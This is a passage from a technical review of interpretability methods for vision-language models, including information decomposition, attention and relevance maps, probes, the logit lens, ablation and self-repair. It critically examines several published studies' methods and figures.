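The dummy text result is the hardest to explain. If every example received the same "Lorem ipsum" passage, the text could not carry any information about which output the model would give. But it got more than half of the credit. Either the estimate was badly off, or the text embeddings contained information from the images.

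### Clusters can hide what the model uses

K-means groups embeddings by whatever makes them differ most, which may have little to do with the answer. Return to the model that reports pneumonia whenever the notes contain "cough" and ignores the X-ray. As before, half of the patients have "cough" in their notes, and shadows on the X-rays agree with the notes in 90% of cases. If the clusters capture both features perfectly, the notes carry 1 bit about the report and the X-ray carries 0.531 bits, all of it redundant:

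R = 0.531, U(notes) = 0.469, U(X-ray) = 0, S = 0

The notes correctly get a score of 100%. Now suppose K-means groups the notes by length, which has nothing to do with coughing or shadows. The text clusters then carry no information, so the 0.531 bits become unique to the X-ray. The X-ray now gets a score of 100%, even though the model hasn't changed and never used it.

How the data are represented can change the PID result even when no information is lost. Liang and colleagues computed PID for points on a plane, first using their horizontal and vertical coordinates as the two sources and then using distance and angle. The total information was the same, but the split between redundancy, unique information and synergy was very different. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to noise in the embeddings, but do not report how many clusters they used or how the scores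 change with that number.

### Dependence is not use

Even a perfect estimate would measure statistical dependence, which can exist without any causal effect. In the pneumonia example, the X-ray carries half a bit of information about a report it did not influence.

PID supports one causal conclusion if the two sources are the complete inputs and the model is deterministic. In that case, a positive value for either the image's unique information or the synergy shows that the image affects at least some outputs. If the model ignored the image, the text alone would determine the output, and both values would be zero. Positive redundancy does not show that the image affects the output, because the model may take the shared information from either input.

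This argument fails for embeddings taken from inside the model, because a text embedding can contain information from the image. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, computed PID at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B on six types of GQA question. As the two sources, they used the average hidden state at the image positions and the average at the question positions. Information unique to the image positions was highest in the first layers and then declined. By the last layer, it made up about 6% of the total, compared with about 82% for information unique to the question positions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model translates visual evidence into its language representations. If so, much of the information found only at the question positions in the last layer may have come from the image.

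Applying Amit and colleagues' formula to Wu and colleagues' average values gives the text a share of 93%, whereas Amit and colleagues reported 57.9% for the same model on the same benchmark. The studies used different samples of questions and different estimators, but the 93% figure suggests that the image hardly mattered, while 57.9% suggests an almost even balance.

Wu and colleagues' numbers may also be unreliable. Their formula sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' information, so one of the unique terms must be zero, but their table lists both as positive for five of the six question types. They report synergy below 2%, but the values in the table average nearly 6%. The total averages 22 bits, enough to identify one of about four million equally likely answers. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and call the terms proxies.

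Wu and colleagues tested their explanation on LLaVA-1.6-7B by blocking attention between the image and question positions in every layer. This should have reduced the information at the question positions if it had come from the image by this route. Instead, the unique information there rose by 4–10% for three of the six question types and fell by at most 3.3% for the others. They interpret the increases as compensation by later layers, but the measure may not track the transfer of visual information.

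### Perturbation returns

Some newer versions of PID avoid clustering the outputs but reintroduce changes to the input. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied 26 open models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They chose multiple-choice questions because the answer options are ready-made categories, and they warn that estimates based on clusters may reflect the clustering instead of the model. They used BATCH, Liang and colleagues' second estimator, which finds Q with small neural networks and can handle continuous embeddings.

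BATCH requires the model's predictions from each modality alone. To get them, Xiu and colleagues replaced the other modality's embeddings with random noise of the same average and spread, so their results depend on a reference value. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the estimated synergy on one benchmark was 1.112 bits whether they summarized the embeddings by the mean, the maximum or the last hidden state. The estimate therefore probably comes almost entirely from the predictions with and without noise, though Xiu and colleagues consider the agreement a sign of robustness.

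Synergy and language-unique information were the largest parts. Vision-unique information was consistently small, partly because a model that sees a photograph without a question cannot choose between options A and D. Models with more synergy also lost more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the image, with rank correlations of 0.74–0.81 on two benchmarks and 0.40–0.46 on the other two. Synergy, which Amit and colleagues' score discards, was therefore a fairly good indicator of how much a model relied on the image. Xiu and colleagues state that PID is correlational and does not establish a causal mechanism.

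Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, found broadly similar patterns in 20 VLMs. Their main experiments use models that also take video and sound. They always include the question and split only the information that the video and sound add, so they don't need to know what a model would answer without a question. Even when a question required both video and sound, most of the information was unique to one of them, more often the video. They also get predictions for a single modality by replacing the other with noise.

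*GeoPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the main directions in which a model's visual tokens vary, and does the same for its text tokens, without using clusters or noise. It treats directions that nearly coincide as shared, and visual directions at right angles to the text directions as unique to vision. It then measures how much information the hidden state at the last input token carries about the correct answer along each set of directions. To measure synergy, it compares matching images with mismatched ones, much as the Perceptual Score does.

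These quantities are only loosely related to the four parts of PID. Kim and colleagues calculate them separately, so they need not add up to the total information. Two modalities can also share a direction without carrying redundant information. For example, a photograph of a blue banana and the word "banana" might both affect the hidden states along a direction that represents colour, but indicate different colours.

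Kim and colleagues also amplified the visual tokens along the vision-unique directions while the model was running. Across 22 VLMs and 14 benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 7.63% in relative terms, which would take a model from 50% to about 54%. This intervention is evidence that the directions can affect the answers, but it does not show how much they contributed before amplification.

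## Does information found inside the model affect its answer?

The scores in the previous section describe a whole dataset. Researchers can also examine the attention weights, gradients or hidden states from a single run. The table lists four common ways to do this.

| Readout | What a researcher computes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map or rollout | Attention weights, from one layer or multiplied across layers | Where information could have moved |
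| Relevance propagation | The output score, divided among the inputs layer by layer | What the output is sensitive to, under a set of rules |
| Linear probe | A classifier trained on hidden states | What is encoded |
| Logit lens | The model's output head, applied to a hidden state from an earlier layer | What is encoded in the same format as the answer |

None of these is enough to show that the model used the information.

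### Attention maps and rollout

An attention head computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. If the rows of Q, K and V are these vectors and d is the length of a key, then

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Output = A · V

An attention map shows part of A, such as the weights that the last position gives to the image patches. The head's output also depends on the values, so a patch with a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

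A map of one layer also misses information that moves in several steps. Attention rollout, which You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, credit to Abnar and Zuidema, multiplies the weights across layers:

Ã(ℓ) = A(ℓ) · Ã(ℓ−1)

Attention rollout starts from the identity matrix. Suppose the attention weight from the last position to the word "banana" is 0.5, and the weight from "banana" to a yellow patch one layer earlier is 0.6. This path adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the patch's score. Rollout usually also adds an identity matrix at each layer to represent the part of a hidden state that passes through unchanged.

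Rollout still leaves out the values and the feed-forward networks. It also gives the same map for every possible answer, as Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP*. The calculation doesn't use the answer being explained, whether that is "yellow" or "blue".

### Relevance propagation

One way to make the map specific to an answer is to weight attention by its gradient. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, compute

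Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + Ā · R

Here ∇A is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the attention weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ replaces negative values with zero. R starts as the identity matrix, and the second line updates it at each layer. In a model that concatenates image and text tokens, the row of R for the position that produces the answer contains a score for every patch and word. Models with cross-attention need further rules, which keep separate maps of how each modality influences the other. Because the method discards negative values, it cannot show evidence against the answer.

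Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs to the last layer, then repeats this for each earlier layer. In a linear layer with inputs x and weights w,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ] × Rⱼ

If a unit with a relevance of 5 received 8 from one input and 2 from another, the inputs get relevances of 4 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what bias terms and small stabilizing constants absorb, so the final scores roughly add up to the output.

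Attention is harder to handle, because it multiplies weights and values that both depend on the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two solutions. Some methods hold the attention weights fixed and pass relevance only through the values. AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between weights and values, then sends the weights' half back through the softmax:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × [R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ)]

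The x are the softmax's inputs and the s are the weights it outputs. Even if every x is zero, the softmax produces equal weights, which AttnLRP treats as a hidden bias term that absorbs some of the relevance. *Revisiting LRP* adds that LRP methods for transformers have ignored positional encoding, the part of the input that records token order, so some relevance is lost.

You et al. show that the rule for products can give arbitrary results. Consider a network that multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the rule assigns 2, 3 and 4 credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the credits are 12, 6 and 6. A measure of use can reasonably depend on how a network computes its output, but both networks use all three numbers, and the order of multiplication is no reason to give one of them more credit.

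The rules also have trouble with the earlier banana and cup cases. Let I be 1 if the photograph is present and 0 if not, and define T the same way for the noun. A network could compute the banana score as min(1, I + T), since either input is enough, and the cup score as I × T, since both are necessary. The table shows the credit the rules assign to the photograph in each case.

| Measure | Banana: min(1, I + T) | Cup: I × T |
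|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing the photograph | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| LRP with AttnLRP's rule for products | ½ | ½ |

The gradient is zero for the banana because I + T is 2, so a slightly weaker photograph would leave the score at 1. In these cases the gradient agrees with removal, and LRP agrees with the Shapley value. Using an undisturbed run avoids strange inputs but does not solve redundancy.

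You et al. also compared the two treatments of attention on BERT, using movie reviews. Holding the attention weights fixed matched the effects of removing single words more closely, although AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. Removing single words is an imperfect test when words are redundant, so this result does not settle which treatment is more faithful.

### Attribution through generated reasoning

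Many VLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a patch can influence the answer through words the model has already generated. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate heatmap for each generated word. At every layer, it computes how sensitive the word's score is to the attention weights on the image patches. It excludes heads that are more sensitive to some text token than to any patch, and rescales the final map to run from 0 to 1. The map therefore compares patches with one another, and a bright patch does not mean that the image mattered more than the text.

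VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, follows indirect routes as well. For each pair of tokens, it measures how well the information that attention carries from the earlier token aligns with the whole attention update at the later one. It puts these links in a matrix, divides by the largest entry to get Ŵ, and adds up all the paths:

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the weight given to longer paths. Suppose γ is 1 and a patch has a direct link of 0.1 to the answer, plus links of 0.5 to each of two generated words, each of which has a link of 0.4 to the answer. The patch's total is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5, most of it indirect. In one example, the important evidence was a police officer's cap. Among 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct links, 51st by the strongest path alone, and second by the sum of all paths.

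A strong path shows that one token contributed a lot to another, but not that different content would have changed the answer. VTRACE traces paths inside the model, but it also relies on masking to set the balance between image and text. *Tracing the Evidence* evaluates the resulting rankings with insertion and deletion tests, and these perturbations provide most of the evidence for the method's accuracy.

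### Probes and their controls

A linear probe predicts a property from a hidden state h:

P = softmax(W · h + b)

Researchers fit the probe's parameters, W and b, to labelled examples without changing the model, then test the probe on new examples. High accuracy could mean that the model encodes the property in a simple form, or that the probe learned the task from its own training data.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to distinguish information encoded in a model's representations from what a probe learns on its own. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A model has no reason to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

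Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, used a simpler control task for images, randomly shuffling the labels. Their probes scored at most 26% on any control task, and mostly near chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because randomly shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new images, so even a probe capable of learning the whole task by itself would fail.

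Even a good control does not show that a property affects the model's behaviour. To test that, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from the hidden states, as mentioned earlier, using a method called amnesic probing. If w is the direction a probe uses, the method replaces each hidden state with

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

It then trains a new probe on what is left and removes that direction too, until no linear probe succeeds. The model continues running from the edited states. Removing any directions can do some damage, so Elazar and colleagues compared the effect with removing the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy in BERT was a poor guide to how much the property mattered for the model's predictions.

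Amnesic probing can leave behind information that only a nonlinear classifier could read. It can also remove too much. In the earlier example of dogs and grass, erasing the directions for "dog" may also erase some of what the model encodes about grass. Like other forms of ablation, it tests whether the model needs the information to produce its answer, rather than whether the model normally uses it.

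### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's output head to the hidden state at an earlier layer ℓ. Using the matrix E from the first section and the model's final normalization step, LN,

z(ℓ) = E · LN(h(N, ℓ))

The result is a score for every word in the vocabulary, as if the model had to answer at that layer. The method needs no training, so unlike a probe, it can't learn the task itself. But it detects only information already in the format of output words. An early layer might encode "blue" in a form that E cannot yet decode.

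The result also depends on which spellings a researcher counts. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) checked six forms of each colour word, including capitalized ones and ones that begin with a space. For the model BLIP-2, counting these forms moved the word for the colour in the picture from an average rank of 170th to about third.

### The blue banana in ten models

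When a VLM calls a blue banana yellow, it may have failed to encode the blue, or it may have encoded the blue but answered from general knowledge. To find out which, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten VLMs on 493 recoloured objects from Golovanevsky and colleagues' dataset. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token and compared the score for the colour in the picture with the score for the object's usual colour.

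In the seven smaller models, the colour in the picture took a stable lead 36–71% of the way through the network, on average. By the last layer, it was ahead in 58% of cases for InternVL2 and 96% for LLaVA-OneVision. Cases where the usual colour was still ahead counted as failures.

Linear probes trained on the seven smaller models had an AUC of at least 0.865 a tenth of the way through the network and at least 0.987 halfway through. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The probes' average confidence differed by at most 0.022 between successes and failures, so the models apparently encoded the unusual colour just as well when they failed. The distance between the hidden states for the recoloured and normal pictures was also similar in both groups and barely predicted which cases would fail (an AUC of 0.528).

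This is good evidence that readable information need not determine the answer, but it has two weaknesses. First, the probes may have detected features that accompany the colour, such as traces of the editing, rather than the colour itself. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would better separate the two. Second, some of the cases counted as failures may have been correct answers. For InternVL2, the last-layer comparison counted 42% of cases as failures, but in another experiment from the study the model gave the right colour 83.6% of the time. Mixing correct answers into the failure group would make the two groups look more alike.

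They also report that the gap between the two colours' scores in the last layer strongly predicted how often a model succeeded (a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models). This is nearly true by definition, because they counted a success whenever that gap favoured the colour in the picture.

#### Patching the image tokens

A test for a causal effect used nine of the models, with 100 recoloured objects for each. It replaced hidden states with those from a run on the normal picture, at the layer where the colour in the recoloured picture had overtaken the object's normal colour.

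| Hidden states replaced | Answers that changed from the colour in the picture to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84% |
| Image positions only | 51–84% |
| Text positions only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

The image positions therefore had a large causal effect on the answers. In six of the nine models, replacing only these positions had at least 99% of the effect of replacing everything. The proportion was lowest in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, at 70%.

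Researchers who study text-only language models often patch only the last token. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues explain that this fails in VLMs because visual information is spread over many image tokens. The choice of layer matters too. After a swap in the middle of the network, the image positions still encode the blue banana, and later layers can copy its colour to the last position again. Patching the last token in the final layer would have to work, because the model computes its next word from that state alone.

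This result also shows, within a single experiment, that a state can encode the answer without being needed to produce it. At the patched layer, the logit lens could already decode "blue" from the last position, yet replacing that state almost never changed the answer. The 0–2% for text positions therefore does not establish Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that those positions contained no relevant information, since later layers may have restored whatever the swap removed.

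The experiment also does not show that general knowledge overrides the picture, because the normal picture shows a yellow banana, so "yellow" is both the usual colour and the colour in the replacement states. The simplest explanation is that the model reported the colour in those states. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also stress that no answer changed in the other direction, but nothing in the normal picture would have pushed the model towards "blue". Using states from a red banana would be more informative, since "red" would suggest that the answer came from the picture and "yellow" that it came from general knowledge.

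Patching mostly explains the cases where the model correctly reported the colour in the picture. For the failures, the evidence that the model encoded the colour without using it still comes mainly from probes. Probes are a poor guide to whether the model uses information, because they can still read it from image states in layers where swapping those states no longer affects the answer.

### Where visual information disappears

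Chandhok and colleagues used probes to find the stage at which VLMs lose visual information. They placed one after the image encoder, one after the adapter and one at the output of the language model, and compared the probes with the model's written answers. The table shows the accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Task | Encoder probe | Adapter probe | Output probe | Written answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
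| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 7% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 7% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 7% |
| Counting | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

For dog breeds and bird species, the information reached the language model but was mostly unreadable at its output. The blue banana failure was different, because the probes could still detect the unusual colour near the end of the network. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that training did not teach the language model to interpret details of breed and species, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. A larger language model helped somewhat, as LLaVA-NeXT named 49.4% of the breeds correctly with 34 billion parameters and 31.0% with 7 billion.

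The output probe does not locate the loss very precisely, because LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers between the adapter and the output, and the breed could have become unreadable in any of them. The model turns its final hidden states into words, so a probe on those states largely matches the answer, which may be why the two columns are so similar.

The last row shows that a probe can also underestimate what a model encodes. Chandhok and colleagues attribute poor spatial understanding to the image encoder because probes on it scored only about 50%. But the language model gets its information about the image only from the encoder. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74% of these questions correctly, while a text-only model scored 25.6%, so the encoder's output must have contained more spatial information than the probe detected.

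The design of the probe may explain the difference. Its input was an average over all the patches, which blurs their positions, and did not include the question. Even if this average showed that a dog and a cat were side by side, it would not indicate whether the question was about the dog or the cat, so the probe could only guess between "left" and "right", which would give an accuracy of 50%.

### Predicting mistakes from attention and hidden states

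In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between how focused a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct, although people often take a sharply focused attention map as a sign of reliability. They tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Across 3,090 examples, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of separate areas of attention and −0.012 for how widely attention was spread. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA did better, with an AUC of 0.725. Probes on hidden states did best, with AUCs on POPE of 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.738 for PaliGemma and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL.

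These results concern whether the model's answers are correct. They don't show whether it used the patches it attended to, since it can rely on exactly those patches and still misinterpret them. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, so both models' accuracy depended on some of the information in those patches. Masking a random 30% for comparison would show whether the patches with the most attention were especially important.

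Mann and colleagues then tested whether the information their probes found affected the model's answers. In LLaVA's last two layers, a probe might rely on only a handful of units, so they disabled the five units most important to the layer 31 probe. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, while disabling five random units had no effect. On questions about identifying objects, accuracy fell from 100% to 91.7%. They describe this as a fragile bottleneck, but the overall drop is only four answers, and the drop to 91.7% could reflect one mistake in twelve questions.

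The other two models' accuracy hardly changed. Disabling 1,000 of PaliGemma's 2,048 units in one layer lowered its accuracy from 97% to 96%. Disabling 2,000 of Qwen2-VL's 3,584 units raised its accuracy from 55% to 57%. Mann and colleagues infer that these models spread the information over many units. Alternatively, the models may never have used the signal that the probe detected. Amnesic probing could help decide between these explanations, because it removes directions until the probe fails and only then checks the answers. Disabling random units, by contrast, might have left the probe able to work on the remaining units.

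*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports many of the same experiments. Its best predictor of correctness based on outputs alone was agreement among ten sampled answers, with a correlation of 0.43. Some of its numbers need checking. The paper lists identical probe scores for two benchmarks in all three models, and it gives Qwen2-VL's accuracy with one feed-forward network bypassed as 65%, while the companion paper gives 60%.

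### The case for internal readouts

Internal readouts can show where information appears in a model and where it is lost, which masking the input and watching the output cannot do. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues asked PaliGemma whether a dog was wearing a collar. The model attended to a single compact area but wrongly answered "No". The logit lens showed that the score for "Yes" rose through the first ten layers before the model suppressed it around layer 14.

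The location of a failure can also suggest how to fix it. On common objects, the output probe for InstructBLIP, another VLM, scored 95.0%, but only 70.0% of the model's written answers were correct. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the information was present in the model but not expressed in its answers. Better training in following instructions might fix that, whereas fixing LLaVA's errors on dog breeds probably requires more training examples of those breeds.

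A probe can be useful even when the signal it finds has no effect on the model. A hospital that wants a warning about unreliable answers only needs a probe that predicts mistakes on its own patients.

But the layer where a readout detects a decision may be the wrong place to change it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to correct three models by adding the average difference between the hidden states for recoloured and normal pictures. At the best layer, this raised accuracy on recoloured objects by 1.4–3.4 points. InternVL2 improved by 3.4 points when they intervened at layer 3, but by no more than 0.3 points at the layer where the logit lens showed the model starting to favour the colour in the picture.

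## Does ablating parts of the network avoid these faults?

Readouts cannot show whether a component affects the answer, so researchers often ablate the component to find out. Ablation leaves the photograph and the question intact, so it avoids out-of-distribution pixels. But later layers still need an input, so the researcher has to choose a reference value to replace the component's output, and that value can put the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. Redundancy is also still a problem, because other components may supply what the ablated one did.

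### What to put in place of a component

Suppose an attention head outputs a single number, 12 for a yellow banana and 8 for a blue one. Later layers subtract 10, and the result is the model's log-odds for "yellow" over "blue". A yellow banana therefore gives +2, or a probability of 88% for "yellow", and a blue one gives −2. Half the pictures show yellow bananas and half show blue ones. The table compares five ways to ablate the head. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct colour, averaged over the pictures.

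| Method | Replacement | What counts as absence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | – | – | 0.13 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | No output at all | 5.00 |
| Resample ablation | The head's output for a random picture | Information about another input | 1.13 |
| Noise | A random number with the usual average and spread | Output without a pattern | 1.07 |
| Mean ablation | The average output, 10 | A typical output | 0.69 |
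| Optimal ablation | The constant with the lowest loss, also 10 | The best fixed guess | 0.69 |

A model that gave each colour a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Zero ablation gives a much higher loss because 0 is so far below 8 that it pushes the later layers overwhelmingly towards "blue". This is the same fault as covering a black cat with black pixels. Resampling uses realistic values, but half of them indicate the wrong colour.

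Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). They compare ablation methods by how much the loss rises when the replacement carries no information about the input, and prove that optimal ablation gives the smallest rise. A random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might equal, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Li and Janson attribute any excess over this minimum entirely to "spoofing", where the replacement gives the later layers misleading input.

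The optimal constant can still be unrealistic. If 90% of the bananas were yellow, the mean would be 11.6, but the loss would be lowest at log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2, which requires an output of 12.2 that the head never produces. The model would then always answer "yellow" and be right 90% of the time. Optimal ablation uses the constant that lets the rest of the network perform best without the component, so it is suited to testing whether good performance on a dataset requires the component. It does not show whether the model used the component for a particular picture.

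### Two comparisons in VLMs

In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) looked for computation that a VLM could skip. In each chosen layer, they replaced the outputs of the attention and feed-forward projections at the image positions with averages from 100 examples. They ablated more and more layers starting from the first, then did the same backwards from the last. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models lost little accuracy with many early or late layers ablated, but much more when the ablation reached the middle layers, roughly 14 to 21 in the Qwen model.

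This does not mean the models could do without the image in the early layers. Each layer adds to the hidden states, so the original visual tokens remained at the image positions for later layers to process. In the ablated layers, however, every image position supplied the same average value to attention, so the text positions could not pick up anything specific to the image. The models still tolerated ablation in the late layers, which suggests that the text positions already held the necessary image information by then.

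Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the early-to-late test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using zeros, Gaussian noise or the output for a randomly chosen real visual token in place of the mean. The mean preserved accuracy most consistently. Zeros and noise reduced it more immediately, especially on science questions. The random token sometimes did as well as the mean, but its results were less stable.

They used only 100 questions from each benchmark to find which layers a model could do without, and such small samples can be misleading. When they allowed accuracy on those questions to fall by up to 5% of its original value, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the full TextVQA test fell from 77.3% to 18.2%.

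In another comparison, zeros did well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, ran a VLM with and without its visual features and computed, for each possible next word w,

Δ(w) = log P(w | image) − log P(w | ablated image)

Their method penalizes words with a low Δ, since the model may be producing them from language priors. With LLaVA-1.5 on MMHal-Bench, which tests for invented details in free-form answers, setting the features to zero gave a score of 3.55 (higher is better). A vector trained to represent "no visual input" gave 3.48, shuffled visual tokens 3.22 and Gaussian noise 3.15.

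The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues did not test the mean, and they replaced the visual features once instead of overwriting outputs in layer after layer. They also wanted the largest possible contrast between the two runs, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues looked for a replacement that would leave the answers unchanged. A disruptive replacement could therefore be good for the first purpose and bad for the second. Shuffled tokens still contain most of the picture's content, which probably reduces the contrast.

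Because zeros and the learned vector scored similarly, Zhao and colleagues infer that zeros are not uniquely harmful. But the scores come from a single GPT-based judge and only 96 benchmark questions, and two replacements could score similarly while changing the word probabilities in different ways. Δ also predicted hallucinated words only weakly, with an AUC of 0.588. A small Δ does not show that a model can do without the image, because Δ was close to zero for InstructBLIP, which answered 82–89% of POPE questions correctly with ordinary beam search.

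### Replacing visual thoughts

Some newer VLMs generate "visual thought" tokens before they answer. These are vectors or codes rather than words, meant to hold intermediate results such as a depth map. Adding them can raise accuracy, but the gain might come from the extra training or the extra positions rather than the information in the tokens. *Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) proposes the Token Replacement Test to find out. The test changes the content of the thought tokens while keeping the image, prompt and number of tokens fixed.

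They trained two VLMs to produce depth tokens and then asked them which of three to five marked points in a photograph was closest to the camera. The tokens were continuous vectors in one version and discrete codes from a fixed list in the other. The table gives the accuracy on 372 images.

| Depth tokens | LLaVA-13B, continuous | LLaVA-13B, discrete | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, continuous | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, discrete |
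|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 74.5% | 77.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| Correct ones | 74.7% | 78.8% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Random ones | 72.6% | 68.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% |
| None, in a model trained without them | 76.7% | 76.7% | 58.9% | 58.9% |

The content of the discrete tokens clearly mattered, especially for Qwen, while the content of the continuous tokens made little difference. Continuous tokens raised Qwen's accuracy by 9.7 points over the version trained without them, and 8.3 points of that gain remained when the tokens were random. Supplying correct continuous tokens improved LLaVA's result by one image.

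Replacing the depth tokens with random ones is not enough to tell whether a model relies on them, because the model still has the photograph. It could normally use the tokens but fall back on the image when they make no sense. Supplying correct tokens is a useful second test, since a model that relied on them should do better when they are more accurate. The continuous versions barely improved, which makes it less likely that they relied on the details of the tokens.

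Zhang and colleagues also tested three existing systems, including CoVT, for which the conclusion depends on what replaces the tokens. CoVT's accuracy on a set of questions about two-dimensional images was 76.3% with its own tokens, 74.7% with noise that matched their usual distribution, 59.0% with zeros and 21.4% with plain random noise. A researcher who tried only plain noise would conclude that the tokens were essential, but the result with matched noise makes their specific content appear almost irrelevant.

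For Mull-Tokens, another of the systems, no replacement changed accuracy by more than about 1.5 points. Repeating the first thought token in every position gave exactly the same accuracy as the original tokens in all four Mull-Tokens comparisons and both CoVT ones. That could happen if the tokens were already nearly identical, so this replacement is a weak test of whether the tokens' content matters.

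The third system is Mirage (unrelated to the study by Asadi and colleagues). Zeros lowered its accuracy on the depth questions from 26.1% to 8.1%, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as high sensitivity. But guessing among three, four or five points would also be right 26.1% of the time on average, so Mirage showed no overall ability to judge depth even without the zeros. A score far below chance suggests that the zeros stopped it from giving usable answers, and unusable answers count as wrong.

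### Self-repair

Even with a good reference value, an ablation can understate what a component did, because later components may compensate, an effect called self-repair. The evidence in the rest of this section comes from text-only models. VLMs contain similar language models, so self-repair may well happen in them too, but these experiments do not test that.

A language model's score for a word before the softmax is its logit. Apart from a final normalization step, the logit is a sum of contributions from all the components. A component's direct effect is what it adds to this sum itself. Its total effect also includes how its output changes the later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

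Self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 5.0, and one attention head directly contributes 0.5 of it. Ablating the head removes that contribution, but the logit falls by only 0.2.

| | The head | Everything else | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Ablation without self-repair | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Ablation as observed | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

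Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network made up for 60% of the head's direct effect. At least three mechanisms could explain the extra 0.3:

- A backup head could begin to contribute 0.3 when the first head fails.
- Another component could have been subtracting 0.3 in response to the head's output, and stop when that output disappears.
- The normalization step divides the final hidden state by its size. If removing the head made the state smaller, dividing by the smaller number could scale the remaining 4.5 up by 6.7%, to 4.8.

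If a backup took over after the ablation, the head did supply 0.5 in the ordinary run, and the 0.2 measures only how much the model's output depended on it. If another component was cancelling part of the head's output, the two together added only 0.2, so the ablation correctly measures the head's overall effect. Rescaling is a side effect of the ablation.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found signs of the first two mechanisms in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the layer's output with its outputs from other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after they ablated an earlier one, and late feed-forward layers subtracted less from the leading answer's logit. For ablations in the middle layers, these responses together restored about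 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected of causing such compensation.

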